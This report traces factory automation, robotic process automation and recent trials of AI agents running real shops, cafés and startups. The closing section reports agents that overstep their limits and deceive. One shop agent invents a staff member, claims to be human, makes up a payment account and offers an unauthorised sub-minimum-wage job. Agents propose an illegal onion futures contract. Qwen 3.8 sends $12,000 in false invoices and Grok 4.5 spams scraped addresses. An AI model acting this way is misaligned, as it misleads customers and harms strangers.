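Machining suits unattended production because metal is rigid, a clamp holds it in a known position, and a camera or gauge can measure the result. Placing electronic components on flat circuit boards has similar advantages. Final assembly is harder to automate. A car's wiring harness, for example, bends differently every time, and a worker has to thread it through the body and feel whether each connector has clicked into place.

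Frequent product changes also make lights-out production harder, since each variant may need new programs, grippers and tests. Fabco-Air makes small batches of custom products, but it is only a partial exception because its staff set up the jobs by day and just the machining runs unattended.

Long processes need very reliable machines. Schmidt (2026), in *Factory visit at Xiaomi*, counts more than 200 steps in making a phone at Xiaomi's Beijing plant. A Xiaomi manager quoted by Chiang (2025), in *One Smartphone Every Six Seconds*, says that 99 percent of the phones come out right. To reach that rate if nobody corrected faults along the way, each of 200 steps could fail no more than about once in 20,000 attempts. A single step that failed once in 50 attempts would bring the rate below 99 percent, so it may be worth keeping a person at that step even when machines do everything else.

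### General Motors in the 1980s

In 1980, Roger Smith of General Motors (GM) said, "Automation came along just in time to save us," according to the Tuck School of Business's *GM and the Great Automation Solution*. He became chief executive the next year and hoped robots would cut labour costs and help GM compete with foreign carmakers. GM planned to go from 302 robots in 1980 to 14,000 by the end of the decade, Assembly Magazine reports. GM ultimately aimed to have a factory with nobody in it except a security guard.

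Estimates of the cost of GM's automation drive vary widely. Assembly Magazine describes a $40 billion capital programme, which also paid for new plants, while Lean Blog (2016) puts the cost at $90 billion over ten years. Even if GM had bought all 14,000 robots, $90 billion would be more than $6 million per robot, so that figure probably includes a lot of ordinary investment.

GM's showpiece was the Hamtramck plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985 with 260 robots and 50 driverless carts, according to *GM's Plants*, part of a University of Texas at Austin student project that draws on press reports of the time. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (1991) repeats the analyst Maryann Keller's firsthand account of robots painting each other instead of the cars, lines standing still for hours while technicians fixed software, and faulty instructions putting body parts on the wrong cars. The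 monitoring computers helped little because they produced more data than workers had time to read, according to the student project's *Results* page. The plant manager, Larry Tibbitts, recalled that simply removing the unproved and misapplied technology improved production.

GM also built a small test plant called Vanguard in Saginaw, Michigan, where 42 workers across two shifts were to make axles with $52 million of new equipment. In April 1988, Kochan's *‘Learning laboratory’ aims to perfect automation concepts* reported that the machining area was fully operational but the assembly area was barely ready for testing.

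Meanwhile, GM and Toyota jointly owned a factory in Fremont, California, called NUMMI. Toyota's managers installed much less technology there, organised the workers into flexible teams and gave them more power to stop the line when they saw a problem. NUMMI was as productive as GM's high-tech plants, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Failure Reasons*. Competition had pushed GM to automate, but automating more did not give it an advantage. This is some evidence against the assumption in the gradual disempowerment scenarios that firms which keep people involved will lose, but it applies only while machines are worse than people, as they often were in the 1980s.

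### FANUC's robots that build robots

FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine controllers, has the best-known unattended line. FANUC (2021) dates its first unmanned night machining to 1980. It had a fully automated line in 2001, according to VnExpress' *No lights, no workers*, and by 2003 the line could build about 50 robots a day and run for up to a month without supervision. FANUC therefore took about two decades to get from an unattended shift to an unattended line, even though it makes its own robots and controllers. One of its American executives told Design World that FANUC switches off the heating and air conditioning there as well as the lights.

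Articles still repeat the figure of 50 robots a day, but this is too low to be FANUC's total output now. It amounts to about 1,500 a month, and the International Federation of Robotics has since put FANUC's production at around 8,000 a month. Despite its automated production, FANUC had more than 7,800 employees in 2020, a third of them researchers, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Japan's 4th Industrial Revolution Secret Weapon*.

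### Tesla's Model 3

In 2010 Tesla bought the NUMMI building, where it later tried much of what GM had tried at Hamtramck. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wanted a highly automated line to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017. Tesla made about 2,000 in the last week of March 2018. Musk told the broadcaster CBS that Tesla had removed a complex network of conveyor belts because it did not work. On 13 April he wrote on Twitter that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake", that it was his mistake, and that "Humans are underrated." Tesla reached 5,000 cars in the last week of June, after putting up an extra assembly line in a tent.

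One of the failures involved a flexible part, the fluffy fibreglass mats that went on top of the battery packs. Musk told investors that a robot with a vision system often failed to pick up the mats or put them in the wrong place. Human hands were far better at it. Tesla then tested cars without the mats, found that they made no difference and dropped them.

### Xiaomi's phone plant

Xiaomi's plant in Beijing's Changping district is the most famous dark factory of recent years. It opened in February 2024 and cost 2.4 billion yuan (about $343 million). ChinaTechNews' *‘So much to learn from China!’ Harsh Goenka reacts* (2026) reported that the Indian industrialist praised the plant on X in October 2026 for making a phone every second with "No workers on the shop floor. No lights. No breaks". According to the article, Xiaomi claims that no production workers are on the floor.

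Visitors to Xiaomi's factory, however, have found people working there. *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory* (Zhakiyanova, 2026) describes "bright, white" assembly halls and about 220 workers who oversee a 310-metre line, inspecting phones and stepping in when something goes wrong. Schmidt, who visited at Xiaomi's invitation, also reports 220 workers and saw people cleaning camera lenses under a microscope. *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026) adds that workers load components into machines and move finished phones to the packaging equipment.

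Xiaomi's statements have often been narrower than the stories about them. According to New Atlas, its founder, Lei Jun, said in 2024 that "100% of the key processes are automated", but this does not specify how many processes are not key. TechSpot reported that Lei's video showed several people monitoring the plant from what he called the War Room. That February, Xinhua's *China's Xiaomi opens new factory in Beijing* (2024) had reported, citing the district government, that robots did "the majority of the work". The company now gives an automation rate of 81 percent. If this is a share of the 200-odd steps, people still do about 38 of them.

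The speed is exaggerated too. A phone every second would be about 31.5 million a year, three times the plant's stated capacity of 10 million. The line that reporters visited makes one every six seconds.

Xiaomi has nevertheless saved a great deal of labour. According to Schmidt, a conventional line needs 450 employees to make 300 phones an hour, while Xiaomi's needs 220 to make 600, so output per worker is roughly four times as high. If demand for phones stayed the same, three out of four of these jobs could disappear without any factory becoming fully automated. Xiaomi can also switch a line to a new model in ten hours instead of a week, which weakens the old objection about frequent product changes. These figures come from Xiaomi, which also chose the conventional line for the comparison.

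### China's other dark factories

*探访“黑灯工厂”* (Wu and Hong, 2026), an article for the state news agency Xinhua, describes a machine-tool plant in Shenyang where hardly anyone was visible at ten at night. Driverless carts brought parts to more than ten large machines, and robot arms loaded them. A workshop manager said that one person used to look after one or two machines at most, and that the automated line had raised efficiency by 50 percent. The plant also uses AI to detect people smoking in important areas, which suggests that people still go there. A mineral-processing plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel is closer to being unattended. Robots inspect and clean the floor, but staff still control production from a room two kilometres away.

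Official counts cover "smart" factories rather than dark ones, so they are a poor guide to how many dark factories exist. China has more than 56,000 basic-level smart factories, according to Wu and Hong. On 19 November 2026 the government added 34 factories to the 15 already in the top tier, including Xiaomi's car plant, as Xinhua's *我国新增34家领航级智能工厂* (2026) reported. To qualify, a factory must use AI in at least 60 percent of the situations the government lists and meet world-leading technical standards. Beijing Daily's *北京项目首次入选领航级智能工厂培育名单* (2026) describes these requirements and mentions no requirement about the number of workers. Xiaomi's car plant has more than 700 robots and an automation rate of 91 percent.

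Robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, better describes the average factory. The International Federation of Robotics published these figures for 2024, and the last column is calculated from them by division.

| Country | Robots per 10,000 employees | Employees per robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | 1,220 | 8 |
| Singapore | 818 | 12 |
| Germany | 449 | 22 |
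| Japan | 446 | 22 |
| United States | 307 | 33 |
| China | 166 | 60 |
| World | 132 | 76 |

Older rankings put China third in the world, with 470 robots per 10,000 employees in 2023, but new Chinese employment statistics "significantly changed" the figure, according to Demaitre's *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (2026). China still accounted for 59 percent of the robots installed worldwide in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the number in use worldwide at 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. Robot density does not directly measure unattended production, since a lathe that runs alone all night is not counted as a robot. But even in South Korea, manufacturers employ about eight people for every robot.

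### Humanoid robots in car plants

Carmakers hope that humanoid robots can do the assembly work that GM and Tesla tried and failed to automate. A robot with arms and hands can in principle use a workstation designed for a person, so the company doesn't have to rebuild the line around it.

Xiaomi has published unusually specific results from its car plant. *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”* (Xin, 2026) reports that over four months the company's robot raised its success rate at loading nuts on both sides of a workstation from 90.2 to 98 percent. That is one percentage point below human workers, so the robot fails twice as often as they do. VnExpress reports that the plant finishes a car every 76 seconds, or about 380 in an eight-hour shift. If each car needs the operation once, the robot would fail nearly eight times a shift and a person about four times.

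The same robot also learned to sort flexible trim panels and fold storage boxes, each with a 90 percent success rate. Xiaomi released a video of it sorting panels nonstop for 15 minutes. By November the robot had completed an eight-hour test on the production line, according to ITHome's *小米机器人首次完成汽车工厂8小时产线级作业验证* (2026). ITHome cites a forecast that a carmaker may fully automate assembly by 2030, but it says humanoids will struggle to handle wiring harnesses and car interiors soon. Musk admitted in January that Tesla's humanoids could not yet do useful production work in the company's factories.

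### Where offices differ from factories

Factory automation has usually stopped short of full autonomy because a few steps were too unreliable or too expensive to automate, not because managers wanted to keep people in control. This supports the industry writers' expectation that people will remain, but not their suggestion that companies will choose where to keep them. If agents become reliable at the last few steps of an office process, the history of factory automation gives little reason to expect managers to keep people on those steps.

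Companies can also change software much faster than machinery. GM had to stop production to debug its robots and remove equipment it had already paid for. An insurer can rewrite an AI agent's instructions in an afternoon, test them on old claims and restore the previous version if they fail. When a better model comes out, the insurer can use it for every claim at once. Office automation could therefore get past its early failures in months, whereas FANUC needed two decades.

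Office tasks are less fixed than factory tasks. Engineers can redesign a part so that a robot can grip it, or discover, as Tesla did, that a car doesn't need the part, but an insurer can't control how its customers write their letters or how their pipes burst. (Robotic process automation, which repeats fixed clicks and keystrokes, is more like a factory line in this respect than an AI agent is.) Errors in office work are also harder to detect. Fabco-Air's cameras can check a metal part against its drawing within seconds, but no instrument can measure whether an insurer was right to refuse a claim.

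A lights-out line also automates few of the decisions that matter in an autonomous enterprise. Xiaomi's system can adjust the pressure of a glue pump when the weather alters the glue, but people decide which phones to make and what to charge for them. An AI agent that runs a shop, by contrast, may set the prices but still need people to stock the shelves. FANUC's robots could work in the dark for a month while people kept control of the company, because the robots did not make its business decisions.

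## Robotic process automation and hyperautomation

By the mid-2010s, offices were adopting robotic process automation (RPA), software that repeats fixed clicks and keystrokes. Between about 2016 and 2021, its sellers made promises that closely resemble today's promises about AI agents. Enough time has now passed to check most of the RPA promises.

### How an RPA robot works

Suppose a building firm receives 2,000 invoices a month by email, and a clerk types each one into the accounting program. To give this job to a robot, someone records the clerk's clicks or arranges the same steps in a visual editor. The robot then does the following for each invoice:

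1. It opens the email and saves the attachment.
2. It copies the supplier's name, the order number and the total from set places on the page.
3. It opens the "New invoice" form in the accounting program and pastes each value into its field.
4. If the total matches the order, it clicks "Submit". If not, it puts the invoice in the clerk's queue.

The firm doesn't have to replace or modify its accounting program, because the robot uses the same screens as the clerk. RPA can therefore work even with very old systems. UiPath, the best-known RPA vendor, sells software that tracks employees' keystrokes and suggests repetitive tasks to automate, as SiliconANGLE (2021) reported.

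The robot finds each button through a selector, a description such as "the button labelled Submit in the second panel". If an update moves the button to another panel, the robot cannot find it and stops. A bad rule can also make it pick the wrong item. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that downloaded medical reports from a laboratory's website. It sometimes saved the wrong content because its rule was to choose the largest frame on the page, which did not always contain the report. The researchers had to find the fault in the logs and rewrite the rule.

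Unusual invoices cause problems even when the screens stay the same. One supplier might combine two orders on one invoice, and another might send a photograph of a crumpled page. If 5 percent of the invoices don't fit the rules, the clerk still has 100 a month to sort out.

### What the vendors promised

Daniel Dines, UiPath's founder, wanted "one robot for every person", a slogan he modelled on Bill Gates's ambition to put a computer on every desk, according to Business Review. In *The State of UiPath in 2019*, Dines (2019) told customers that RPA would be a $16.2 billion market by 2023, citing the research firm Forrester. According to the title of Forrester's report, $12 billion of that would be for services, such as consultants' fees for setting up robots, which leaves about $4.2 billion for software. Gartner (2022) projected software spending of $3.4 billion for 2023, so the software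 forecast was somewhat too high.

Gartner used the word "hyperautomation" for finding and automating as many processes as possible with RPA, AI and other tools. Gartner (2021) called this "a condition of survival" and forecast that companies would spend $596.6 billion in 2022 on software that enabled it. But 95 percent of that sum was for products such as accounting, supply chain and customer management systems, which companies had been buying for decades. Gartner also expected companies that combined hyperautomation with redesigned processes to cut their operating costs by 30 percent by 2024.

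UiPath went public in April 2021 with a mission of enabling "the fully automated enterprise". Its prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2021), estimated the market at more than $60 billion. UiPath counted the world's companies with at least 200 employees and assumed that each would spend as much as a customer near the top of UiPath's range for companies of that size. It also promised "resilient" robots that used AI to recognise buttons after a screen changed, so it claimed to have dealt with moved buttons before language models were in wide use.

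### How far companies got

Most companies tried RPA, but few used it on a large scale. Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?*, a 2017 survey of more than 400 people, found that 53 percent of organisations had started using RPA but only 3 percent had more than 50 robots. Later surveys counted automations instead of robots. The share of organisations with more than 50 automations rose from 4 percent in 2018 to 8 percent in 2019 and 13 percent in 2020, according to ITPro's *Almost three-quarters of businesses now use automation technologies*.

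Deloitte's *Automation with intelligence* reported that 74 percent of respondents were implementing RPA by 2021–22. Deloitte also reported that the number of organisations using automation at scale had doubled since 2018. Doubling the 2018 figure of 4 percent gives 8 percent, which is below the 2020 figure of 13 percent, so either progress had reversed or the surveys are not comparable.

Fifty automations is also a low threshold for a large company. Deloitte helped a European bank automate 50 accounting and reporting processes, which in the first year freed a quarter of the capacity of the teams involved but left the bank far from fully automated.

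In four successive surveys, respondents named fragmented processes as the main obstacle to further automation. If one office of the building firm checks invoices against orders and another checks them against delivery notes, the firm needs two robots, or its managers have to agree on one method. In 2021–22, 41 percent of organisations had no company-wide automation strategy, although Gartner had called hyperautomation necessary for survival. These figures, like McKinsey's estimate that most organisations still work as they did in the industrial age, give little support to the idea that organisations that automate slowly soon go out of business.

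### The 30 to 50 percent failure rate

Articles about RPA often repeat that 30 to 50 percent of projects fail. The figure comes from the accounting and consulting firm EY, which wrote in *Get ready for robots* (2016) that "we have seen as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". EY did not define failure or report how many projects it had looked at. Companies often hired it to rescue projects that had gone wrong, so it probably saw a higher share of failures than is typical. It also had a reason to stress the danger of proceeding without help.

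People stated the claim more firmly as they repeated it. EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) attributed the figure to "an EY study". UiPath, which had no reason to exaggerate failure, also cited it in *Why Some RPA Deployments Fail*. The figure is best read as one consultancy's impression that first attempts often went badly. It doesn't show how many of those companies succeeded on a second attempt.

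According to EY, some companies went wrong by trying to remove people from a process completely. EY recommended automating the easiest 70 percent and leaving the rest to staff, because automating the last 30 percent could double the time needed to build the robot. It also found that an employee could learn to automate a simple task in a day or two, but needed at least two weeks of classes and two to three months of supervised practice to build robots reliable enough for daily use.

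### Upkeep and savings

EY warned that companies underestimated the work of running robots after launch, but did not estimate the cost. If a company had 50 robots that each broke three times a year, and each repair took a day, it would need 150 days of a developer's time a year, or roughly two-thirds of a full-time job. The company could afford this if the robots did the work of 20 clerks, but not if they did the work of only one.

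Many companies did save money. In Deloitte's 2017 survey, those that had put RPA into regular use recovered their investment in 11.5 months on average. In 2021–22, those past the pilot stage reported an average cost reduction of 32 percent, presumably in the work they had automated and not across the whole company. But more than half of respondents had never calculated their savings, and those that had may have been better managed. EY noticed that employees freed by a robot tended to "drift off" to other tasks unless managers reorganised the team. Customers might then get better service, but the wage bill would stay the same.

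### UiPath since its listing

UiPath's shares have done far worse than its business. The company sold them at $56 each when it listed in 2021 (UiPath, 2021), and they reached $76 that June. On 24 September 2026 they traded at $12.65, 77 percent below the listing price, according to StockStory's *Why UiPath (PATH) Stock Is Down Today* (2026).

Over roughly the same period, UiPath's annual recurring revenue more than tripled, from $580 million in January 2021 to $1.998 billion in October 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *UiPath ARR to pass $2B as AI needs ‘exactness, governance, and trust’* that the company lost $92 million in the year before it listed but made an operating profit of $80 million in its latest quarter.

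Slowing growth disappointed investors. Recurring revenue grew by 65 percent in the year before the listing and by 12 percent in the latest year. Existing customers used to increase their spending by 45 percent a year and now increase it by 8 percent. Rising interest rates have also hurt software shares, so the share price doesn't only reflect investors' view of RPA. But investors in 2021 seem to have paid a price that assumed something close to the fully automated enterprise. The company is now profitable, with revenue of about 3 percent of the market it had described.

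### The same vendors and "agentic automation"

In December 2025 UiPath described itself as "a global leader in agentic automation". Other established RPA platforms have also moved towards AI agents. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), many now let users insert an agent as one block in a scripted workflow, for example to draft a reply to a customer.

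| | RPA, 2017–2021 | Agents, 2025–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promise to employees | "A robot for every person" (UiPath) | Every employee becomes an "agent boss" (Microsoft) |
| Goal | "Fully automated enterprise" (UiPath) | "Autonomous enterprise" (SAP) |
| Name for the software | "Digital workforce" (Deloitte) | "Digital labor" (Salesforce) |
| Stages | Fewer than 10 automations; 11 to 50; 51 or more (Deloitte) | Human-led; agent-led with humans in the loop; fully agentic (McKinsey) |
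| Urgency | "A condition of survival" (Gartner) | An "inevitable future" (Gartner) |
| Forecast | Operating costs 30 percent lower by 2024 (Gartner) | Agents make at least 15 percent of daily work decisions by 2028 (Gartner) |
| UiPath's estimate of its market | More than $60 billion | $142 billion |

Between RPA and agents, the slogans have changed less than the stages used to describe a company's progress. Deloitte's stages for RPA were based on how many tasks a company had automated, while McKinsey's stages for agents are based on how much the software decides. Even a company with 500 RPA robots has delegated no judgement to them, because people wrote every rule they follow.

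Quartr's *UiPath (PATH) Q3 2026 earnings summary* gives the $142 billion estimate. UiPath's revenue from AI is much smaller: as of January 2026, AI products accounted for $200 million of its $1.853 billion in recurring revenue, according to Parameter. StockStory's *Why UiPath (PATH) Stock Is Falling Today* (2026) reported that 18 of UiPath's 20 largest deals included AI by the summer, but that the company said customers were taking longer to decide as they weighed fixed scripts against AI.

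### Agents against scripts

There are good reasons to expect agents to automate more work than RPA did. A language model can read an invoice in an unfamiliar layout, recognise that a "Send for approval" button has replaced "Submit", and email a supplier who left out the order number. *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (2026) argues that RPA's division of tasks into automatable and non-automatable no longer holds, because agents can attempt the non-automatable ones, though with varying success.

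Scripts can still be better than agents on routine tasks with stable screens. Schulz and colleagues had a script and an agent each collect reports for the same 69 patients from the same website twice, a week apart.

| | Script | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions about which documents to download | 98.9 percent | 96.5 percent |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.03 | $0.19 |

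The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small, cheap model, and a stronger one might well have been more accurate. The website's layout stayed the same throughout, so the experiment never tested the agent's main advantage, which is coping with layout changes. That advantage could easily outweigh the difference in running costs. If a developer charging $75 an hour took four hours to repair the script after a redesign, the $300 bill would equal the agent's extra cost on about 1,900 reports. The study involved only 71 reports in each round. A clinic with that few reports might save money with an agent that could cope with the redesign, while a large hospital might do better to repair the script.

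Agents also do less well when they have to click through screens as RPA robots do. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 729 tasks across three business software platforms. Agents that used the web pages completed 69 to 80 percent of the tasks, depending on the model. Agents that wrote code to send instructions directly to the software completed 73 to 79 percent, at less than half the cost with every model. One agent using the web page to order an iPad had trouble with a frame, much as Schulz's script had.

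These success rates are not directly comparable with the script's 98.9 percent, because the agents had to work out many different tasks from written instructions, while a programmer had prepared the script for a single task. Newer models would probably score higher. The cheaper method works only if a program accepts direct instructions, and companies often bought RPA because their old programs did not.

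Better models don't fix inconsistent processes, the obstacle that Deloitte's respondents named most often. If two offices check invoices differently, an agent can follow either method, but a manager still has to choose one. UiPath's latest products include Cartographer, a tool that maps how a company's processes actually run, which suggests that many customers still don't know how their own processes work.

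Agents still need upkeep, but the work differs from maintaining scripts. Someone has to revise an agent's instructions when company policy changes and retest it when the vendor replaces the model. Testing is also harder because an agent can produce different results from the same task. Schulz's agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, with the same patients and instructions. A script that can't find the "Submit" button usually stops, whereas an agent looks for another way to finish the job. This normally helps, but it could lead the agent to click "Pay now" on an invoice nobody has approved.

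Companies can combine agents with fixed code. Schulz's agent decided where to click, while fixed code filtered and downloaded the reports. A language model can also write a script that the company runs cheaply without the model, then repair the script when a page changes. This would reduce the maintenance that made large numbers of robots expensive.

At the building firm, a script could then enter the 1,900 ordinary invoices while an agent handled most of the 100 unusual ones. RPA left the unusual ones to the clerk, so the firm kept someone who knew how to do the work. If the agent handled 80 of them, the clerk would see only about one invoice per working day, and the firm would have little reason to keep the post.

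## Trials of AI agents running real businesses

Since 2025, a few companies have tested whether AI agents can run a whole business, including choosing what to sell, setting prices and sometimes hiring people. This goes beyond the work of RPA robots and factory machines, which carry out processes that people have designed. The businesses have been tiny, but the trials provide the most direct evidence on whether a company could do without human managers.

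### Project Vend

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems, opened a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It consisted of a small fridge, a few baskets and an iPad for payment. An agent called Claudius, based on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, the office messaging program. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent.

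Claudius could find suppliers for unusual products, and it refused requests for dangerous ones. But it lost money, often through mistakes that few human shopkeepers would make. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25 percent discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Its worst loss came from quoting prices for tungsten cubes, which had become an office craze, without checking what they cost.

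On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. It stopped claiming to be human only after it recorded in its notes a meeting, also imaginary, in which security staff explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

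Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. The business expanded to New York and London, and losing weeks became rare.

Anthropic also put Claudius under a chief executive agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but granted roughly 89 percent of them. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its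 weaknesses.

Checklists helped more. Claudius had to look up the price and delivery time before quoting for a new product. Its prices rose and delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. A separate agent that designed T-shirts and other merchandise also did well, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly defined job. It is hard to be sure how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and customers had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

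The agents also proposed deals that would have been illegal. One engineer asked Claudius to fix a price now for onions to be bought in January. The chief executive agent called the idea "brilliant" and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which one side would pay the other the difference if the market price moved. The United States has banned such contracts for onions since 1958, but the agents dropped the plan only after another employee told them about the law. After a different employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the offer was well below California's minimum wage.

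Claudius could not pay suppliers, so it had to ask a person before each purchase, even when the shop was profitable.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs imposed fewer restrictions on the shop it opened on San Francisco's Union Street in April 2026. Stan (2026), in *The AI store manager fired its first human*, reports that the company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a payment card and instructions to make a profit. Luna, which is based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. The shop sells books, candles, prints, games and a tungsten cube that costs $162 wholesale and is priced at $225.

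People do the physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes employees greeting customers and restocking the shelves. It is less clear how many decisions people make. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, lists orders and schedule changes that nobody approved beforehand. But in Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said major purchases and changes to opening hours needed approval from people at Andon Labs. One of them had also told Luna to stop deferring every decision and had questioned its automatic reorders of bottled water. An agent's description of its own work is weak evidence. Luna's voice system, for example, had said it would phone the interviewer back, although it cannot make outgoing calls.

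In August the shop dismissed an employee for the first time. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, which sometimes left the shop closed for hours. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but then did nothing more for months because it had lost track of the attendance rules it had written. After Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable, Luna recommended dismissal. Andon Labs staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Luna was then too quick to recommend a replacement, who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview.

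Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, so the trial shows little about how agents would treat people without those protections. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, said that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. He is more worried about future models, because he thinks developers are increasingly training them to pursue goals ruthlessly.

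By mid-August the shop had made sales but no profit, though four months is a short time for any new shop to become profitable. Barmann sees no clear purpose for it except to market Andon Labs. The publicity surely helps the company, but Andon Labs has also published embarrassing details that an advertisement would leave out.

### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, with an agent called Mona based on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that it had a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, secured permits for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff. The baristas made the food and drinks and received Mona's instructions over Slack.

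Mona was worse at routine ordering. Sometimes it bought too much bread, and sometimes it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once), because records of old orders dropped out of it. That doesn't explain every mistake. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode.

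By May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. Some of the spending paid for setup, so the early loss was not a good guide to how the café would do later.

At a conference on 1 June, Petersson said of the vending business that he didn't think "humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He thought AI could already run a vending company, might run something like Walmart in two years and could manage health care in five. He advised large companies to let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one to find out where it failed. He also said Andon Labs' businesses had no human decision-makers, which fits poorly with Luna's account of needing approval and with the later dismissal.

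The café's finances had not improved by the autumn. It had taken roughly $200 a day in its first month, but Tuutti (2026) reported on 12 November, in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the model's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. If customers now spend $8 each, nine of them bring in $72, which would not pay a barista for a full day even if the model were free. Cheaper AI would therefore not save the café without more customers.

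This is consistent with what Petersson said about vending machines. He told the same conference that agents do better in simpler businesses and that cafés are messier. But an agent that cannot yet make one café profitable gives little support to a two-year forecast for a company with thousands of shops.

### Starting a business from nothing

Other trials gave agents much less time. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent that took over a simple phone app with 61 users. The agent made several useful changes to the code but spent most of its time looking for a way to reach customers. After 24 hours, the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the agent had spent $99.50.

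Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports a larger trial from September. Seven models each received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that the providers blocked them, and then sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it had not done, which Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Another agent chose to do nothing for over 40 hours. The agents spent about $360 on the businesses, while running the models cost around $2,800.

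Andon Labs used the strongest publicly available models for its latest trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses on 30 November with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited messages and human help, and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. The models still passed some tasks to a person, and GPT-6.2 Astra made 21 such requests.

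| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models. Astra came first because it spent the least, only $65 per business on advertising. It also interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. Fable's business, which printed same-day funeral programmes, had the highest revenue, $338 from two sales, but also the largest loss, $503.

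Fable may have been closer to breaking even than these losses suggest. It turned 1.7 percent of clicks on its advertisements into sales, while businesses run by people typically convert about 4 percent. At 4 percent, the same advertisements would have brought in about $1,640, compared with total spending of about $1,710. This estimate assumes that the extra orders would have cost nothing to fulfil, which is roughly true for documents but not for services such as visits from a Santa actor.

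The trial also had no human competitors. Most people who started a business on a Monday would have lost money by Thursday, and a contest that short rewards a model for doing nothing. Polsia and Medvi have found many paying customers, but a human founder chose each business and had months to build it.

### Vending-Bench and the Remote Labor Index

Simulations can cover much longer periods. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, restock the machine and pay a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The record has risen by about $822 a month.

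Vending-Bench measures whether a model can pursue a simple goal consistently for a long time. Its simulated shoppers come to the machine and buy according to the price, season and weather, so it doesn't test whether the model can attract customers to an unfamiliar business. This may be why GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of the leading model, sold nothing in the real trial. The score also leaves out the cost of running the model, which produces 60 to 100 million tokens in a simulated year, or $600 to $1,000 worth at an assumed price of $10 per million. A café with ten customers a day could not afford this, though an agent that made $15,000 easily could.

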